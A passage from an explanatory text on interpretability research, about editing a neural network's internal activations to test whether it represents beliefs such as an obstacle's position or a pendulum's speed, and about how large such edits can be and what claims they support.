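Part of the answer is that an unusual combination can consist of ordinary values. When Shih and colleagues flipped the hidden bit, the activation contradicted the text that the model had just written. Ordinary runs don't produce that conflict, but they do produce both values of the bit. The edit was the average difference between the two states, projected onto the bit's directions, and the model still computed the next state from the edited value. Similarly, an edit can place an obstacle on the left while the camera shows it on the right.

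A natural difference also requires only an input, so the agent need not have encountered the scene before. A simulator can render a new scene, and the resulting latent state provides a reference. The initial check matters more here, because the model may not represent the new scene correctly.

The edit size is harder to choose when no available input produces the intended belief, such as a speed far beyond anything in the simulator. A researcher could extrapolate from natural differences at lower speeds, but the result would depend on how the network behaves far from its training data. Francisco and colleagues ran into this problem with their pendulum.

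Grant and colleagues argue that whether a large, unnatural edit is acceptable depends on the claim it is meant to support. Such an edit can test whether a vector can make a robot stop. But if the claim is that the robot stops because it represents an obstacle, the edited state has to work through the same computation the network uses when it sees a real one. For a belief that no input can produce, there is no such computation to compare with, and making the edit larger does not create one.
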